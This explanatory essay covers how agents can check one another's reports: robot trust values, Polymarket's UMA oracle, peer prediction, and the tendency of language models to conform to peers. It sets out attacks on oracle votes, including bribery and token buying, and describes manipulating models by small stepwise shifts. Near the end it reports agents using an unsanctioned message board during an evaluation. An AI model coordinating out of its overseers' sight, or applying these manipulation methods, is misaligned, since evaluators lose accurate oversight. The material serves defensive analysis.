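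They agree, but the passage may still be blocked. The procedure prevents P from leading the others to different conclusions, but it doesn't check whether P's report is true. The second condition can even make matters worse when P is honest but has a faulty sensor, because it requires the others to adopt P's mistaken value. Any group that only exchanges opinions, including language models that vote, can likewise agree on something false.

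Signatures remove the limit on how many liars the group can tolerate. If P signs both "clear" and "blocked", the other robots can compare the two messages and see that P contradicted itself. But if P signs one false report and sends it to everyone, comparing messages won't expose the lie.

### Evidence from the radio signal

Unlike the generals, robots can get evidence from the physical signals that carry their messages. In earlier work, Stephanie Gil and others used these signals to detect Sybil attacks, in which one robot pretends to be several. A receiver measures how strongly a signal arrives from each direction. Robots in different places usually produce different patterns, while one robot using two names produces very similar patterns for both. Faking a pattern is harder than putting a false name in a message, because the robot has to make its signal arrive from somewhere else.

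Each measurement gives a trust value between 0 and 1, where a value above ½ suggests an honest sender. One value may be badly wrong, so the receiver combines many. In *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems*, Yemini, Nedić, Gil and colleagues (2021) worked out what a team can achieve with such values.

Each robot starts with a number, such as its estimate of a temperature, and the team tries to agree on an average. The robots follow these steps:

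1. For each neighbour, a robot subtracts ½ from every trust value it has measured and adds up the results.
2. It trusts the neighbour if the total is zero or more, and ignores it otherwise.
3. It replaces its own number with a weighted average of that number and those of the neighbours it trusts.
4. It keeps measuring trust values, and repeats the process.

The main theorem says that the honest robots' numbers will converge to a common value with probability 1, however many liars there are. It relies on several assumptions:

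- The honest robots can all reach each other through a chain of honest robots, and these links don't change.
- Trust values average more than ½ for honest neighbours and less than ½ for liars.
- The measurements are independent of each other, and those for any one neighbour follow the same distribution over time.
- No robot can send a number beyond a known limit without giving itself away.

In the proof, the chance of misjudging a neighbour falls so fast as measurements accumulate that each robot makes only a finite number of mistakes. After the last mistake, every honest robot ignores every liar, leaving ordinary averaging among the honest robots.

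The liars may already have shifted the numbers by then. The theorem allows the common value to fall anywhere between the lowest and highest starting numbers, including the liars' own. Yemini and colleagues therefore have the robots measure trust for a while before averaging, and prove that the liars' possible influence shrinks exponentially with the length of this wait.

### How many observations are enough

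Suppose each measurement simply says "honest" or "liar" and is right 60 per cent of the time. Count "honest" as 1 and "liar" as 0. For an honest neighbour, the average is 0.6, which is d = 0.1 above ½. After n independent measurements, the chance that the receiver wrongly distrusts this neighbour is at most

e^(−2nd²).

With n = 150, the exponent is −2 × 150 × 0.01 = −3, and e⁻³ is about 0.05. So 150 measurements that are each only slightly better than a coin toss bring the upper limit on the chance of error down to about 5 per cent. The actual chance in this example is lower, about 0.5 per cent.

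| How often each measurement is right | Measurements needed for a 5% limit |
|---|---|
| 55% | 600 |
| 60% | 150 |
| 70% | 38 |
| 80% | 17 |
| 90% | 10 |

If each measurement's advantage over a coin toss is halved, the receiver needs about four times as many measurements to check a report with the same confidence. Measurements no better than a coin toss can't verify the report, however many the receiver collects.

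Independence matters just as much. If the measurements come in batches of ten identical readings, 150 of them contain only 15 independent ones. The limit on the chance of error then rises to 74 per cent, and the actual chance to about 21 per cent. Yemini and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption may fail when the robots and everything around them stand still, because a misleading reflection from a wall would then affect every reading. Moving the robots a little between measurements would help.

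The 5 per cent error rate also applies to one robot's judgement of one neighbour. If 15 honest robots each judge 30 liars, they make 450 judgements, and about 22 would be wrong at that rate. A large team therefore has to wait longer than a pair of robots.

Yemini and colleagues simulated a team of 15 honest robots and up to 30 liars. All the liars could send messages to every honest robot. In that network, methods that rely only on the content of messages could have guaranteed success against at most two liars. The trust values averaged just 0.55 for honest robots and 0.45 for liars, but once the honest robots had waited for 150 measurements, the liars had a negligible effect on the result.

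This is better than the limit of 47 per cent that the formula gives for d = 0.05. The formula allows for measurements that jump between 0 and 1, whereas the simulated measurements stayed fairly close to their average. Even with the most variable measurements, the actual chance of misjudging a neighbour after 150 of them was only about 0.02 per cent.

The simulation generated trust values that met the theorem's assumptions, so it tests the procedure but not whether radios can produce such values. Radio evidence can expose one robot that uses five names, but it can't expose a robot that reports a false temperature under its own name, because that robot's signal is normal. To catch it, the other robots would need trust values from another source, such as a camera or their own thermometers.

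Even if perfect trust values exclude every lying robot, the team can still agree on a wrong answer, because it settles on a weighted average of the honest robots' starting numbers. If a manufacturing fault makes every honest robot's thermometer read two degrees too high, the agreed temperature will be too high by the same amount.

### When looking is enough

A receiver can rely on its own observations when it can directly observe what the sender describes, with little extra effort, through a channel the sender doesn't control. Radar meets these conditions for a car in plain view. It measures the car's position directly, it is already running, and the sender can't change the echo by changing its message.

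The satellite attack worked because the attacker controlled the channel. A car can guard against this by checking its satellite position against readings from its own motion sensors, as *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* also proposes. If the satellite data give a speed of 145 km/h while the wheels and motion sensors show that the car is parked, the car should stop broadcasting its position.

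How often B can check depends on the time and resources each check takes. The robots could collect 150 measurements because they took them from messages they were receiving anyway, whereas rerunning a ten-minute software test 150 times would take more than a day.

If B can't see the place in question and so can't check A's report, it could treat warnings and reassurances differently. B can slow down gently when A warns of a cyclist behind the van, which delays it by a few seconds if A is wrong. But if A says that the road behind the van is clear, B should drive as if it had heard nothing, because a mistake could kill someone. False warnings can still do harm under this rule. The 2026 attack worked mainly by causing needless braking, and a car that brakes hard may be hit from behind. B should therefore save hard braking for dangers that its own sensors confirm, or that are too close to leave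 time for checking.

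## Prediction markets that pay for true reports

Suppose the shop and the customer had put the refund for the vase into a smart contract, a program that pays out automatically and runs on a blockchain (a transaction record that many computers keep jointly). The contract holds $50 and releases it to the customer if it receives the message "broken". It will follow this rule without error, but it cannot check the vase, so it would also pay for an undamaged one if it received that message. It therefore needs a service that reports the vase's condition, which programmers call an oracle.

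If a website publishes the fact, a proof of what its server sent may be enough to establish it. But Sui's *Resolution Patterns*, a guide for blockchain programmers, points out that no price feed reports whether a team won or an event occurred. The usual design lets someone assert the answer and makes them pay if it proves false.

The prediction market Polymarket has tested this design with large sums of money. Its users trade tokens that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 9 cents means traders give the event roughly a 9 per cent chance. An oracle called UMA determines which tokens pay.

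### Bonds and challenges

UMA calls its oracle "optimistic" because it accepts a claim unless someone objects. Polymarket's *Resolution* gives the steps and the typical amounts:

1. A proposer claims an outcome and posts a bond of $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can dispute the claim by posting $750 as well.
3. If nobody does, the claim stands and the market pays out.
4. A first dispute leads to a fresh proposal. If someone disputes that too, the people who hold UMA's own token vote on the answer.

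Take an undisputed claim. A proposer asserts that a team won its match, two hours pass without objection, and the proposer gets the $750 back with a reward, which Polymarket Guide's *UMA Oracle* puts at $2. That is very little for the risk. If p is the chance that the proposal is wrong and costs the bond, the proposer profits on average only if

2 × (1 − p) > 750 × p,

which means that p must be below 2/752, or about 0.27 per cent. A proposer with nothing else to gain should wait until it is more than 99.7 per cent sure.

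If the claim reaches a vote and the voters decide that the team lost, the proposer loses its $750 bond. The disputer gets its own $750 back plus half the proposer's bond, for a profit of $375. The other $375 goes to neither of them. Since the disputer risks $750 to gain $375, a dispute is profitable on average only if it has more than a two-thirds chance of succeeding.

A bond deters lying only if someone is likely to dispute a false claim. If a false claim would win the proposer $10,000 in the market, and c is the chance that someone successfully disputes it, lying pays whenever 10,000 × (1 − c) is more than 750 × c, which means whenever c is below 93 per cent. Traders who stand to lose will probably notice a false claim in a busy market, but two hours may not be long enough in a market that few people follow. A $750 bond and a dispute that takes four to six days would also be excessive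 for a $50 vase.

### How the token holders vote

UMA's voters lock up, or stake, their tokens, and each vote counts in proportion to the voter's stake. Voters submit secret votes for 24 hours, then reveal them over the next 24. An outcome wins once it has 65 per cent of all staked tokens. Anyone who voted against the majority, or didn't vote, loses part of their stake to the voters who sided with it.

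The payments reward voters for agreeing with one another, in the hope that each voter will expect the others to choose the true answer. Suppose a voter gains 10 for siding with the majority, loses 10 otherwise, and thinks "yes" has a 70 per cent chance of winning. Voting "yes" is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average, and voting "no" is worth −4. These averages are the same even if the voter is certain that the true answer is "no".

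A voter can safely expect an honest majority when the facts are plain, but in a doubtful case it has a reason to vote with whichever side looks stronger. Secret voting makes it harder to tell which side that is, but voters argue about the cases on Discord, a public chat service, before they vote.

### The Ukraine minerals market

In March 2025 a Polymarket contract that had attracted about $7 million asked whether Ukraine would agree to Donald Trump's proposed minerals deal before April. CoinDesk (2025) reported that the probability of "yes" rose from 9 to 100 per cent between 24 and 25 March, although Ukraine and the United States hadn't reached an official agreement. The contract resolved "yes", paying anyone who had bought at 9 cents about eleven times their stake.

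ForkLog relayed a report that one holder cast 5 million tokens through three accounts, a quarter of all votes, and profited from the result. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* names an account, BornTooLate.eth, with about 1.3 million tokens, and reports that no one made a large profit. The account may have been one of the three, but the two reports disagree about whether the vote made money.

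If 5 million tokens were a quarter of the votes, there were about 20 million in all. Under the 65 per cent rule that UMA now publishes, "yes" needed at least 13 million, so voters other than the large holder must have supplied at least 8 million. Some may have voted "yes" because they thought it was right and others because they expected it to win, but UMA paid both the same.

Polymarket called the episode "unprecedented", according to The Block's *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet’s resolution* (2025). It conceded that the market had resolved "against the expectations of our users" but refused to refund them, as Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* records. A spokesman for the foundation behind UMA told the Wall Street Journal in 2026 that the foundation had never seen credible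 evidence of manipulation, and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost money.

The Journal's analysis, in Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, suggests this account is incomplete. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half the votes. The Journal could link at least 60 per cent of active voters to Polymarket accounts. Over a year, at least one voter had money on the outcome in more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five. The rules allow this. One such voter argued that people without a stake spend five minutes at most on a case, while he had a reason to study it. He may be right about the effort, but his stake also gave him a reason to vote for his own bet.

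In August 2025 UMA restricted who may propose outcomes on Polymarket (The Block, *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*). There were 37 approved addresses, according to Catenaa's *UMA to Limit Polymarket Resolution Proposals to Whitelisted Users to Reduce Disputes* (2025). The restriction should prevent careless proposals, but the trouble in March came from the vote, which UMA did not change.

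A larger change began in October 2026, when Polymarket started testing a system that can take outcomes from UMA, the rival oracle Chainlink or other sources. The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) gives 2 November as the tentative date for using it in new markets. UMA's contracts for the new system also let each question have its own bond, according to OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit*, so a market worth $100 million doesn't have to rely on the same $750 bond as a small one.

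Polymarket says that only 0.2 per cent of its contracts go to a vote, but those include some of the largest. Bloomberg Tax's *Nine Crypto Whales Dominate Polymarket Disputes Worth Billions* found that 230 contracts, which had attracted more than $1 billion in trading, went through the dispute process in April 2026.

### When everyone agrees on the facts

Two disputes in 2026 were mainly about what the question meant. Strategy, a company with large bitcoin holdings, sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May and disclosed the sale on 1 June. A contract on whether it would sell any by 31 May had more than $60 million in trading. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test*, Polymarket held that nothing had confirmed the sale before the deadline, and the price of "yes" fell below one cent. After a UMA vote, the contract resolved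 "no".

If B had used this market to find out whether Strategy sold bitcoin in May, both the price and the final result would have misled it. Traders make money by predicting how the voters will rule, so the price reflects the expected ruling, even when a company filing shows the event happened.

In the other case, traders had bet more than $345 million on whether the United States and Iran would reach a peace deal, and the contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities. Daily Tribune's *Crypto bettors divided over U.S.-Iran peace agreement* (2026) summarises the dispute over whether that condition had been met. One side cited statements describing the end of military operations as "immediate and permanent". The other replied that the arrangement reopened the Strait of Hormuz for only 60 days and that nobody had signed anything.

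More than 99 per cent of the voting power backed "yes" while voting was under way on the contract with a 15 June deadline, according to the Turkish report *Trump'ın tek bir cümlesi Polymarket'teki 120 milyon dolarlık pazarı karıştırdı*. NEWSru.co.il's *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт на платформе* (2026) reported in July that the memorandum between the US and Iran was only temporary, because it committed them to 60 days of talks on a final agreement. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, noted that nine token holders controlled half the voting power. They were also being paid to agree, so B shouldn't treat their votes as independent reports.

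Bonds can't settle disputes like these, because both sides may be honest. The solution, as with a formal statement in Lean, is to examine the wording before relying on the result.

### When corrupting the vote pays

UMA relies on its token's price to deter a dishonest majority. Voters must wait a week to withdraw their stake. UMA argues that if they had voted against the facts, the token would lose much of its value in that week and they would lose money.

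Suppose an attacker buys N tokens at price P and sells them after the vote at a lower price, P′. Let G be its winnings from the false outcome, and C the costs it can't recover, such as bonds and fees. The attack makes money if

G > C + N × (P − P′).

In the Ukraine case, which had 20 million votes, an attacker who bought 13 million tokens from existing voters at a hypothetical price of $1 each would hold 65 per cent of the total.

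| Fall in the token's price | Loss on 13 million tokens |
|---|---|
| 50% | $6,500,000 |
| 10% | $1,300,000 |
| None | $0 |

If the price halves, the attack is profitable only if the false outcome earns the attacker more than $6.5 million plus C. The attack costs more if existing voters won't sell, because tokens from elsewhere add to the total stake. The attacker then needs N tokens such that N/(20 million + N) = 0.65, which is about 37 million tokens.

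An attacker would hardly recover a $6.5 million loss from a $7 million market, but might recover it many times over from one with $345 million in trading. Trading volume counts every resale, so the amount anyone could win is smaller. The attacker can also use the same tokens to vote on several disputes at once, so its combined winnings can offset a single loss.

The price will fall only if other people recognise the result as false. If the question was ambiguous, many will think the voters were right, so P′ will be close to P and the attack will cost almost nothing. UMA is therefore best protected on questions with obvious answers, but those questions rarely reach a vote.

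The attacker may not need tokens. With the earlier payoffs of +10 and −10, suppose it promises 21 to anyone who votes for the false outcome and ends up in the minority. If the true outcome wins, those voters receive 21 − 10 = 11, while honest voters receive 10. If the false outcome wins, its supporters receive 10 and honest voters lose 10. Voting falsely pays better either way, so if all the voters choose the higher payoff, the false outcome wins and the attacker owes nothing. Blockchain developers call this a "p + epsilon" attack. The voters have to believe the promise, but a smart contract can hold the money and pay it out automatically once the votes are public.

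### Paying for reports that nobody can check

UMA handles only questions that voters can check against public evidence. Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, is meant for claims that nobody can ever check. It pays an agent according to how well its report predicts another agent's report.

Suppose agents A and C separately examine photographs of returned parcels, and the shop throws the goods away. From long experience, B knows that each agent sees a break in 20 per cent of parcels. When one sees a break, the other does too 40 per cent of the time. When one sees no break, the other sees one 15 per cent of the time.

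If B simply paid $1 for matching reports, A would have a reason to lie. After seeing a break, A expects $0.40 for reporting "broken" and $0.60 for reporting "intact", because C probably missed the break.

Peer prediction corrects for this. B turns A's report into a forecast q of the chance that C will say "broken", using 0.40 if A says "broken" and 0.15 if A says "intact". It then pays A

1 − (x − q)²

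dollars, where x is 1 if C says "broken" and 0 if C says "intact". The closer the forecast, the higher the payment.

| A's report | Paid if C says "broken" | Paid if C says "intact" | Average if A saw a break | Average if A saw no break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Broken" | 0.6400 | 0.8400 | 0.7600 | 0.8100 |
| "Intact" | 0.2775 | 0.9775 | 0.6975 | 0.8725 |

If A saw a break, reporting "broken" pays an average of 0.4 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.84 = 0.76, compared with 0.6975 for "intact". If A saw no break, reporting "intact" pays more. In both cases, A earns an average of 6.25 cents more by telling the truth, as long as C is also honest.

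B had to know the 40 and 15 per cent in advance. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) removes this requirement by asking each member of a large group what they think and how many of the others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted. People who see a break take it as a sign that others will see one too, so they expect "broken" to be more common than the group predicts, which gives them a reason to answer "broken".

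Suppose 40 per cent of the group say "broken". Those who saw a break predict that 40 per cent will say so, and the rest predict 15 per cent. The geometric mean of these predictions, which Prelec's formula uses, is about 22 per cent, so "broken" scores ln(0.40/0.22), about 0.59. For "intact", the actual share is 60 per cent and the mean prediction 74 per cent, so it scores about −0.21. "Broken" wins with the higher score even though most of the group said "intact", whereas a minority answer can never win a UMA vote. A separate payment rewards accurate predictions.

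### When all agents give the same answer

In the example with two agents, honest reports earn A an average of 0.2 × 0.76 + 0.8 × 0.8725 = $0.85. If A and C both always say "intact" without opening any photographs, each earns $0.9775. Neither can gain by changing its answer alone, because A would get only $0.84 for saying "broken" while C kept saying "intact". Honest reporting is also stable once it is established, but these uninformative reports pay more and take no work.

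Later schemes address this objection by comparing reports across many tasks. In a simple version, A earns $1 if it agrees with C about the same parcel, and loses $1 if its report on a second parcel matches C's report on a third. Honest agents agree about the same parcel 76 per cent of the time. Their reports on different parcels match by coincidence 0.2² + 0.8² = 68 per cent of the time, so A earns 8 cents on average. If both agents always say "intact", their reports always match in both comparisons, and they earn nothing.

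Agents can still cheat by basing their reports on something irrelevant that both can see. If A and C say "broken" whenever the order number is even, their reports always match for the same parcel and match half the time for different parcels. They earn 50 cents each, about six times as much as honest agents, and B learns nothing about the vases. B can guard against this by inspecting a random sample of the parcels itself.

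*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) used peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, because a strong model may be able to fool a weaker one that grades it. The paper reports that the method was effective and resisted deception, but its success depends partly on how the models' errors are related. Models trained on much of the same text may make the same mistakes, and a shared mistake predicts other models' answers just as well as the truth does. Training also uses the score to change the model, whereas B can't retrain an agent that belongs to someone else and has to rely on payment.

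### What the payments assume

A payment for honesty also has to outweigh what A could gain by lying. In the two-agent example, falsely reporting "broken" costs A 6.25 cents on average. If the lie gets A's operator a $50 refund, B has to multiply the payments by more than 800 (50/0.0625). An honest agent would then earn about $680 per report, far more than the vase is worth.

B can subtract $680 from every payment without changing A's incentives, because the amount is the same whichever answer A gives. An honest agent then breaks even on average. But whenever A says "intact" and C says "broken", A receives 0.2775 × 800 = $222 and owes $680, so B needs a deposit of at least $458 to guarantee the difference. An honest A would lose $458 on 12 per cent of parcels, and few operators would agree to this for a $50 refund. If B can check some reports directly, an ordinary bond is cheaper and doesn't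 punish A for C's mistakes.

All these schemes also assume that the payment reaches someone who controls the report. The money a language model earns goes to its operator. An operator who keeps losing bonds can rewrite the model's instructions or replace the model, and has more reason to do so if a good record brings in more work. An attacker who has taken over A with a prompt injection doesn't care whether the operator loses its bond. The bond can still cover some of the damage to B if the rules award it to B.

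## Teams of language models that weigh each other's answers

B could also ask several agents the same question, without paying for honesty, and accept the answer most of them give. Agreement among A, C and D is useful evidence if they examine the photographs of the vase separately, but if C and D read A's answer first and repeat it, B is counting one opinion three times.

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch tested how people respond to a group that contradicts them. Each subject had to say which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), his subjects went along with the group on about 32 per cent of these trials. Researchers have since put language models in the subject's place, replacing the actors with scripted answers.

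### How often models abandon a right answer

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) tested 11 models on 3,299 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered alone, then again after seeing the answers of six other agents, who all agreed. In some runs the model also saw earlier rounds in which these agents had always been right or always been wrong, but it wasn't told which. The averages below are for the largest model in each of five families.

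| What the other agents did | Right answers that the models abandoned |
|---|---|
| Gave a wrong answer, with no history | 23.5% |
| Gave a wrong answer after being right in earlier rounds | 31.3% |
| Gave the right answer after being wrong in earlier rounds | 47.2% |

A good record therefore made a false answer more persuasive. The result in the last row is stranger, because the model switched to a wrong answer almost half the time even though the other agents had confirmed the answer it gave on its own. If a source is always wrong, its reports are some evidence against what they claim, but a few bad rounds are a poor reason to abandon an answer the model had already worked out.

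Models that gave way easily did so whether the group was right or wrong. Qwen2-7B abandoned 95.3 per cent of its right answers when the others were wrong, and corrected 98.7 per cent of its wrong answers when the others were right. The figures for Llama3.1-70B were 9.2 and 12.0 per cent. Asking a model why it changed its answer doesn't help much. Llama3-70B acknowledged the group's influence in 160 of 254 cases, but Qwen2-72B did so in only 7 of 260.

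*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, August 2026) reports a larger experiment, which tested 23 open-weight models on general knowledge (MMLU), hard science (GPQA) and short factual questions (SimpleQA). On MMLU, the models gave up 11.2 per cent of their right answers for a wrong answer from one peer, and 22.8 per cent when four peers agreed on the wrong answer. With four peers, the rate was 54.8 per cent on GPQA and 71.0 per cent on SimpleQA. Resistance increased with a model's knowledge of the subject but not with its size.

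Some of those right answers were lucky guesses, which a model has no basis for keeping when its peers disagree. When Hussain and Nielbo counted only the right answers that a model had kept after one peer gave a wrong answer, four wrong peers still overturned 14.7 per cent of them on MMLU.

Most of these models are open-weight and less capable than the best available. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six current models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled a blank in ten sentences, 100 times per sentence, and the blanks had no right answer. When ten invented participants all chose a word that the model sometimes used, that word's share of the model's answers rose by 49 percentage points on average. The rise was 30 points for an unused word close in meaning to the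 model's favourite, and zero for an unused word far from it in meaning. Five participants had almost as much effect as ten.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could therefore lead a model to a distant answer through a series of small, plausible steps. They didn't test this, but it resembles the attack on cars that shifted a neighbour's position by a few centimetres at a time.

It isn't clear how much of this behaviour depends on other agents. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) compared answers attributed to peers with the same answers attributed to nobody, and much of the effect remained without the attribution to peers. The cause matters little for B, because a false answer can mislead a model whether or not it appears to come from another agent.

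### Confidence, titles and past agreement

Sounding certain didn't make the peers more persuasive. When they stated their wrong answer with great certainty, they overturned 18.6 per cent of right answers on MMLU, compared with 22.8 per cent when they stated it plainly. Hussain and Nielbo found the same pattern on the other two tests. Adding a one-line reason raised the rate slightly, to 24.9 per cent. This is only mildly reassuring, because a lying agent can make up a reason as easily as it can claim to be sure.

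*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested four small models that saw six peers disagree with one another. When one peer was given a label such as "team leader", the models abandoned 20.6 per cent of their right answers, up from 15.6 per cent, and corrected slightly fewer of their wrong ones.

The KAIROS benchmark, from *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025), tested how a model's history with its peers affects its response to their answers. It showed models earlier quiz rounds and varied how often the peers had agreed with them. When peers proposed a plausible wrong answer, Qwen2.5-14B kept 67.5 per cent of its right answers if those peers had never agreed with it, and 54.0 per cent if they had always agreed. The peers who had always agreed were also better at correcting its wrong answers, but only by about five percentage points.

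KAIROS calls this history "trust", but the history records agreement rather than accuracy. An agent that makes the same mistakes as B will often agree with B, yet it is the least able to correct those mistakes. If B uses past reports to decide whom to trust, it should count only the reports it has checked.

### When listening to others pays

Qu and colleagues concluded that models are easier to mislead than to correct. Replacing a divided group of peers with six wrong ones raised the share of right answers that models abandoned by 47 percentage points, while replacing it with six right ones raised the share of wrong answers they corrected by only 19. But the divided group already favoured the right answer, because three members gave it and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The final rates were much closer. Models abandoned 62.9 per cent of right answers when all six peers were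 wrong, and corrected 51.5 per cent of wrong answers when all six were right. In the larger models that Hussain and Nielbo tested, correcting a wrong answer was more common than abandoning a right one.

Neither result shows whether a model does better with peers than without them, because that also depends on how often the peers are right, which the experimenters decide. Let p be the model's accuracy alone and g the chance that a unanimous group is right. Let a be the share of right answers that the model loses to a wrong group, and c the share of wrong answers that a right group corrects. Seeing the group's answer raises the model's accuracy if

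(1 − p) × g × c > p × (1 − g) × a.

Hussain and Nielbo's averages give the following thresholds. The losses here include right answers that changed to something other than the peers' answer.

| Test | Right alone | Right answers lost (a) | Wrong answers corrected (c) | Listening helps if the group is right more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | about 75% | 25.1% | 59.6% | 56% of the time |
| GPQA | 37% | 58.9% | 70.0% | 33% of the time |
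| SimpleQA | 9% | 82.2% | 94.3% | 8% of the time |

Conformity can help. On SimpleQA, the models scored so low on their own that following almost any group would have improved their results. But in KAIROS, each peer was right only about a third of the time. Even after the most successful training method, the models still averaged less with peers (60.7 per cent) than alone (65.6 per cent).

Telling a model to stand firm doesn't solve the problem. Hussain and Nielbo tried five instructions that demanded an immediate answer, and those that clearly protected right answers also made the models reject more corrections. On MMLU, asking the model to reflect raised the share of right answers it kept by 7.9 percentage points but lowered the share of wrong answers it corrected by 15.3 points.

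The model did better when it worked through the question first in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where it could derive the answer. It kept 77.9 per cent of its right answers, up from 70.7, and corrected 72.5 per cent of its wrong ones, up from 62.9. In subjects that depend on memory, reasoning made no clear difference. The researchers chose this division of subjects after seeing the overall pattern, so it needs a new test, but it is plausible because a derivation gives the model evidence that didn't come from the group.

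The thresholds in the table apply when the group is equally likely to be right whether the model is right or wrong. If the group and the model tend to make the same mistakes, the group is least reliable on the questions the model gets wrong, and the thresholds rise.

### Why three agreeing agents may be worth only one

Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.8³ = 0.512, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6 per cent of the time. If all three repeat one source, they are right or wrong together, so the majority is right 80 per cent of the time, the same as a single agent.

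B will often be unsure which of these it is dealing with. Suppose there is some chance that all three copied one source, and otherwise they worked independently. If B starts at 50 per cent and all three say "yes", Bayes' rule gives:

| Chance of a common source | Majority is right | Likelihood ratio when all three say "yes" | B's belief in "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.6% | 64 | 98.5% |
| 10% | 88.6% | 20 | 95.2% |
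| 50% | 84.8% | 6.3 | 86.3% |
| 100% | 80.0% | 4 | 80.0% |

A one in ten chance of copying barely affects the majority's accuracy, but it removes two-thirds of the weight of a unanimous answer.

Adding agents can make this worse. With the same one in ten chance of copying, a unanimous answer from three agents has a likelihood ratio of 20, but one from 20 agents has a ratio of only 4.5. Twenty independent agents who are each right 80 per cent of the time would almost never all agree, so when 20 agents do, they most likely copied.

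Agents can make the same mistakes without exchanging messages. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent by chance.

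Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. A Google model and a Writer model with no publicly known connection chose the same option on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. B therefore can't assume that two accurate models from different companies make independent errors.

Some wrong options are tempting to anyone, so the 60 per cent doesn't prove that the models learned their mistakes from the same texts. It also doesn't show how often both models are wrong about the same question, which can matter more. Suppose two agents are each right 80 per cent of the time on questions with four options. If their errors are fully independent, both are wrong on 4 per cent of questions, and when they agree, their shared answer is wrong 2 per cent of the time. If, when both are wrong, they pick the same option at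 Kim's rate of 60 per cent, the 2 per cent rises to 3.6 per cent. If both are also wrong on 10 per cent of questions instead of 4, it rises to 7.9 per cent.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a test question picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the vote often failed to select it. This was partly because of shared errors and partly because an equal vote lets weak models outnumber the best one.

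### Debate and plain voting

B could let the agents see one another's answers and revise their own before it counts them. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared this approach with just counting answers, using five copies of the same model on seven sets of questions. In the debates, the agents revised their answers over several rounds and then voted.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
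|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Much of the difference came from arithmetic, where the Qwen agents scored 99 per cent by voting. When they debated and each saw all the others' answers, they scored 76 per cent with two rounds and 67 per cent with three. Debate did slightly better than voting on some other test sets, including medical questions. These are small models from 2024, though on two sets a model with 32 billion parameters also did about as well by voting as by debating.

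Choi and colleagues explain the result by modelling each agent's belief as a bag of balls. If every bag starts with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, each agent answers correctly 60 per cent of the time. In each round, an agent hears five answers, including its own, and adds a matching ball for each. On average three of the five are right, so the bag then holds six right balls out of ten, which is still 60 per cent.

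A single debate can change the agent's belief in the right answer, raising it to 80 per cent if all five answers happen to be right and lowering it to 30 per cent if all are wrong. But the average belief over many debates doesn't change, which makes the process what mathematicians call a martingale. The agents become more alike without becoming more accurate, so their agreement after a debate is weaker evidence than the same agreement before it. B should collect their answers before they see one another's, much as UMA keeps votes secret until everyone has voted.

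In the bag model, agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. Discussion can do better if something makes right answers last longer than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues showed this by freezing an agent's answer once it was right, which raised accuracy on formal logic from 50 to 68 per cent in one form of debate but required knowing the right answers. A practical substitute, in which agents kept or adopted the majority's answer, improved on ordinary debate but didn't beat the plain vote on average.

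For some claims, though, one agent can supply a check that the others lack. If it produces a proof that Lean accepts, or a test that exposes a bug, the others can run it and keep the result, however many of them disagreed before. Discussion may also help when agents contribute different knowledge. When Choi and colleagues gave agents roles such as doctor and psychologist, debate scored up to 84.2 per cent on medical questions, compared with 82.4 per cent for voting. On school mathematics, however, voting still scored higher, at 93.7 per cent compared with 89.0 per cent for debate.

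Agents sometimes check one another's claims without being asked. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) studied about 1,200 OpenAI agents that shared an unsanctioned message board during an evaluation in July 2026. Some reproduced or tested what others had posted, and in one case hundreds of agents changed their plans after a second agent reproduced a result. METR doesn't say how often this happened. The agents also shared a false belief that the scoring program would read the record of their actions. Their agreement came from a single source, a paper about the evaluation.

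### Weighting agents by their record

A plain vote treats all agents alike, but B may know that some are more reliable. If B has checked an agent's past claims and found r correct and s wrong, a simple estimate of its accuracy is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

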